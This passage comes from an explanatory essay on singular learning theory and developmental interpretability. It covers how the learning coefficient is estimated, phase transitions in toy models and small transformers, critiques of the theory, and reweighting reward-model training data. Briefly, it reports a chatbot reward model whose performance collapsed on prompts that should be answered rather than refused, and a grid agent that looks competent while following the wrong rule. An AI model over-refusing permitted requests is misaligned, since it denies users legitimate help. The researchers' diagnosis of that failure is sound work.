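SERI MATS gave Hoogland a mentor, Hubinger, and a setting in which to write about alignment. Hubinger later helped to fund and advise Timaeus. This support explains much of how an enthusiast for an unusual theory came to run an organisation, but not why he chose that theory. Nothing in Hoogland's post suggests that Hubinger proposed it.

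Grants allowed people to stay in the field. Volunteers had run the reading group at metauni, whereas donors paid for Carroll's sequence and then for Timaeus. Between the two, Carroll worked independently on developmental interpretability with money from Lightspeed Grants. He later joined the Gradient Institute in a post that Timaeus jointly funds, according to the institute's profile of him. Without such money he might well have remained a hiking guide or taken another job that left little time for Watanabe's work. But the grants came after the early theses and seminars, and the donors backed people who already knew the theory.

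The founders of Timaeus wrote in 2023 that scientists were beginning to think about alignment "on their own" as the risks became more visible, and that the question was when they would contribute. The progress of AI was also a large part of why Murfet moved into the field. Some mathematicians would probably have turned to alignment around then even without the Roblox seminars, though they might not have chosen singular learning theory.

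## What the research found, and the objections to it

The founders of developmental interpretability had set aside six months to check whether they could find any transitions inside a network. They needed to know λ for networks far too large for anyone to calculate it by hand. In August 2023, a month after the programme was announced, Lau and colleagues published a way to estimate λ, and most of the later experiments depend on this method.

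### Estimating λ for a trained network

The method lets the weights wander near w*, the setting that training reached, and measures how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby settings are almost as good, the rise is small and so is λ. The wandering follows a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n

The first term favours weights that fit the n data points well. The second works like a spring of strength γ that pulls the weights back towards w*, so that the sample describes this solution rather than a distant one. Because β is below 1, the data constrain the weights less than they would in the ordinary posterior.

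Exact sampling would take far too long, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, a program computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill and slightly towards w*, and adds random noise. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. After discarding the early steps, the program averages the loss over the rest. The estimate is

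λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − loss at w*)

With 10,000 data points nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.0046 gives an estimate of about 5.

To see why this works, suppose the spring is weak and the loss rises as the square of the distance in some direction. That direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss no matter how steep it is, because the weights move less where the slope is steeper. Multiplying by nβ leaves 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing. For a regular model with d parameters, this gives the correct total, d/2.

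Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi had derived exact values, and it stayed accurate up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't distinguish them, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower λ̂ and better accuracy on new images. Nobody knows the true λ of such a classifier, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar runs.

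No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the density properly in a finite run, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes, citing Hitchcock and Hoogland. The paper adds that tuning the sampler without known values to check against can take a lot of resources.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on a network small enough to analyse by hand. Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six, with only one input non-zero at a time. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many of the important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six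 inputs, while a pentagon ignores one.

The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher λ (8.5 against 7). This is because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias, and each adds a half to λ. The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work at realistic sample sizes, at least in a model where the phases are known in advance.

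They then trained the same network by gradient descent. The loss plateaued at values belonging to the known polygons, and the estimated λ rose as the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. But they never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, which was the clearest of the Bayesian transitions. The two solutions may be too far apart, or separated by too high a barrier, for gradient descent to get from one to the other.

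Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that a Bayesian phase transition underlies every dynamical transition in training, though a Bayesian transition need not show up in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

### Stages in two small transformers

The next test used transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), previously titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, credits Murfet with the original idea. The team trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a 50,000-parameter transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve and marked a stage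 boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in each network that matched the stages.

| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| | 900–6,500 | Learned common longer phrases; began using word position |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Formed heads that attend to the previous token |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads; began learning from context |
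| | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression model | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became worse on unusually large inputs; many weights fell to zero |
| | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

A token is a word or piece of a word. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Prior" was followed by "Art" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Art" after the next "Prior". Other researchers had already found these heads, so Hoogland and colleagues could check their stages against a known structure. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not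 clearly show the boundaries between stages.

The matches are suggestive, but Hoogland and colleagues already knew the stage boundaries when they looked for changes, and a network changes in many ways during training. They ask for further work to establish a causal link. In the simplest version of the theory, λ rises as the loss falls, but the estimated LLC fell during the language model's third stage and during two stages of the regression model. A lower λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

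### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) doubted the significance of singular learning theory (SLT), above all as an explanation of why trained networks generalise, or do well on data they have not seen. SLT describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent on a finite dataset. Another objection in the wider debate is that the central idea, that networks are biased towards simple functions, dates from the 1990s and needs no algebraic geometry.

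In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one defender conceded that several points still lacked a satisfactory mathematical treatment, but said the theory had removed enough of the mystery that settling them no longer felt urgent. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré accepted that the theory did not yet offer everything people wanted from it, such as results for finite samples. He argued that Skalse's preferred explanation was itself a study of singular models and could count as part of SLT. Counting it as SLT would not settle whether λ explains why networks generalise.

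The later *Compressibility Measures Complexity* supports λ as a measure of simplicity. It proves that one can transmit a dataset by sending a description of a network and then the data encoded using that network, and that the extra message length depends on the LLC. This result, too, describes behaviour as the amount of data grows without limit.

A more practical reply is to treat Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training and test its predictions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of the best possible, and proves a version of Watanabe's formula for regret. The formula predicts that agents move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

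Researchers trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply and the local learning coefficient (LLC) rose at each change. The middle phase matters for alignment because an agent tested only with the cheese in the corner could look competent while following the wrong rule.

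### When a sudden drop is not a phase transition

One objection, raised in the comments under Timaeus's launch announcement, is that a loss curve can stay flat, drop and flatten again without a switch between two solutions. The two-weight model w₁w₂x can illustrate this. Suppose the right answer is y = x, the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)², and both weights start at 0.01. Under continuous gradient descent, the product s = w₁w₂ grows at the rate 2s(1 − s). The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.4 in the first 3.5 units of time, then to 0.005 in the next 2.2. The weights grow slowly at first because each one's gradient is proportional to the other. The curve is S-shaped even though there is no competing minimum for the network to leave.

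Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the shape of the loss. Chen and colleagues had it because they could calculate the phases and sample the posterior. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve instead of the loss to divide training into what they called "developmental stages". *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the term "phase transitions" more loosely, for jumps in the estimated LLC during training. Such a jump is a dynamical transition. Under the antecedent hypothesis, whether a Bayesian transition lies behind it has to be settled by experiment.

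Large models may not have many clear steps. Murfet granted this in 2025, and Hoogland and colleagues had already expected changes in larger models to be more gradual. A large model learns many things at once, so small jumps could add up to a smooth curve. That weakens the original plan of watching for the moment when a dangerous capability forms, though much of the later research does not depend on sudden steps.

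### From stages to training data

One newer method estimates, without retraining, how each part of a network would respond to a slight change in its training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. They sample around the trained weights as for the LLC, but vary only one attention head, and record the overall loss and the loss on a particular token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two losses, up to a term that is the same for every token. If perturbing a head tends to raise both losses, the head probably helps to predict that token.

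Baker and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of a 3-million-parameter language model and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern, which they linked to finding word boundaries, accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four training runs they examined. Earlier work had already identified the circuit, so this was more a successful check of the method than a discovery.

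The hope behind such work is that the posterior depends on how a model computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Murfet and Troiani call this idea "structural Bayesianism" in *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which studies Turing machines, an abstract model of computation. They present its extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation, starting with the desired change in a model and solving for the change in training data that should produce it. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* applied the method for the first time outside small models and synthetic tasks. It used a reward model, which scores answers to guide the training of chatbots. Such models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, partly because people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of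 comparisons across open datasets.

They trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters, estimated how each training pair affected its results on the RM-Bench benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and trained it again. The longer or more formatted answer is the worse one in the benchmark's Hard comparisons and the better one in its Easy comparisons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

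| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The drop on Easy was deliberate, because the target was set to lower results there and raise them on Hard. Results on Hard rose by 14.2 points, close to the 13.2 reported for the best comparable method, though its developers tested that method on a different model. But the targets and the main scores both came from RM-Bench. Accuracy on the separate RewardBench 2 fell in both versions, so the method made the model less biased but not clearly better at judging answers.

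Wang and colleagues also used the weights to trace a collapse in performance on prompts that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. They traced it to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with a further experiment. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model from another family. These were all research models, and none of the studies reports a change to the training of a deployed model.

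### An outside test at a billion parameters

Much of this evidence comes from people connected with Timaeus or Resolution. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), reports a test from the University of California, Los Angeles. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved training checkpoints, closes nested brackets. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for this task by altering components and observing the predictions. They compared these results with the geometry only after identifying the circuit.

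Ji and colleagues first found a problem with the usual estimator. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected almost nothing else. The researchers therefore kept their samples inside a region where the predictions barely changed.

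At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's curvature followed changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But each component's curvature correlated almost as well with the median importance across the whole model (0.50), so much of the agreement reflected a general trend.

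They also tested whether SLT adds anything to ordinary curvature, which statisticians measured long before Watanabe. In principle it does, because λ distinguishes a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power from one that is completely flat. But in Pythia-1B, the fourth-power correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. The test covered one model and one artificial task, and Hoogland and colleagues had found the LLC more informative than curvature in their regression model. Still, the result is the most serious experimental challenge so far to the claim that the full theory is needed for large models.

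A related objection concerns finite data. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post on the alignment forums, the theory's approximation can be badly wrong for networks with many parameters, and its guarantees require singularities that stay exact no matter how much data there is. Adding 0.000001 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss w₁²w₂² shows the second problem. With infinite data, this changes λ from 1/2 to 1, but with a thousand data points the model still behaves almost as if λ were 1/2.

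An estimate made at a finite sample size would pick up the useful value, which partly answers the objection, but the result would then depend on the scale of measurement. Ji and colleagues found this dependence in Pythia-1B, where the estimate kept growing as they gave the loss more weight and did not settle on one value. Researchers have applied LLC and susceptibility methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but running the estimator on a large model does not establish that it measures λ.

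### Could it speed up AI?

Filan asked Murfet in 2024 whether SLT advances AI capabilities. A theory that explains how networks learn might also help developers train stronger ones. The tools published by then mostly measured networks during or after training, so the danger depended on what someone might later build with them.

Patterning makes the worry more concrete because its mathematics allows any benchmark result as a target. A developer could target losses on coding problems instead of biases. With fifteen targets, patterning raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points without any new training data, although accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. Gains of that size are unlikely to change the pace of AI progress, and developers can also improve reward models by collecting and filtering more data. If the method becomes much more effective, its safety benefits will be hard to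 separate from its commercial ones, because both come from better control over what a model learns.
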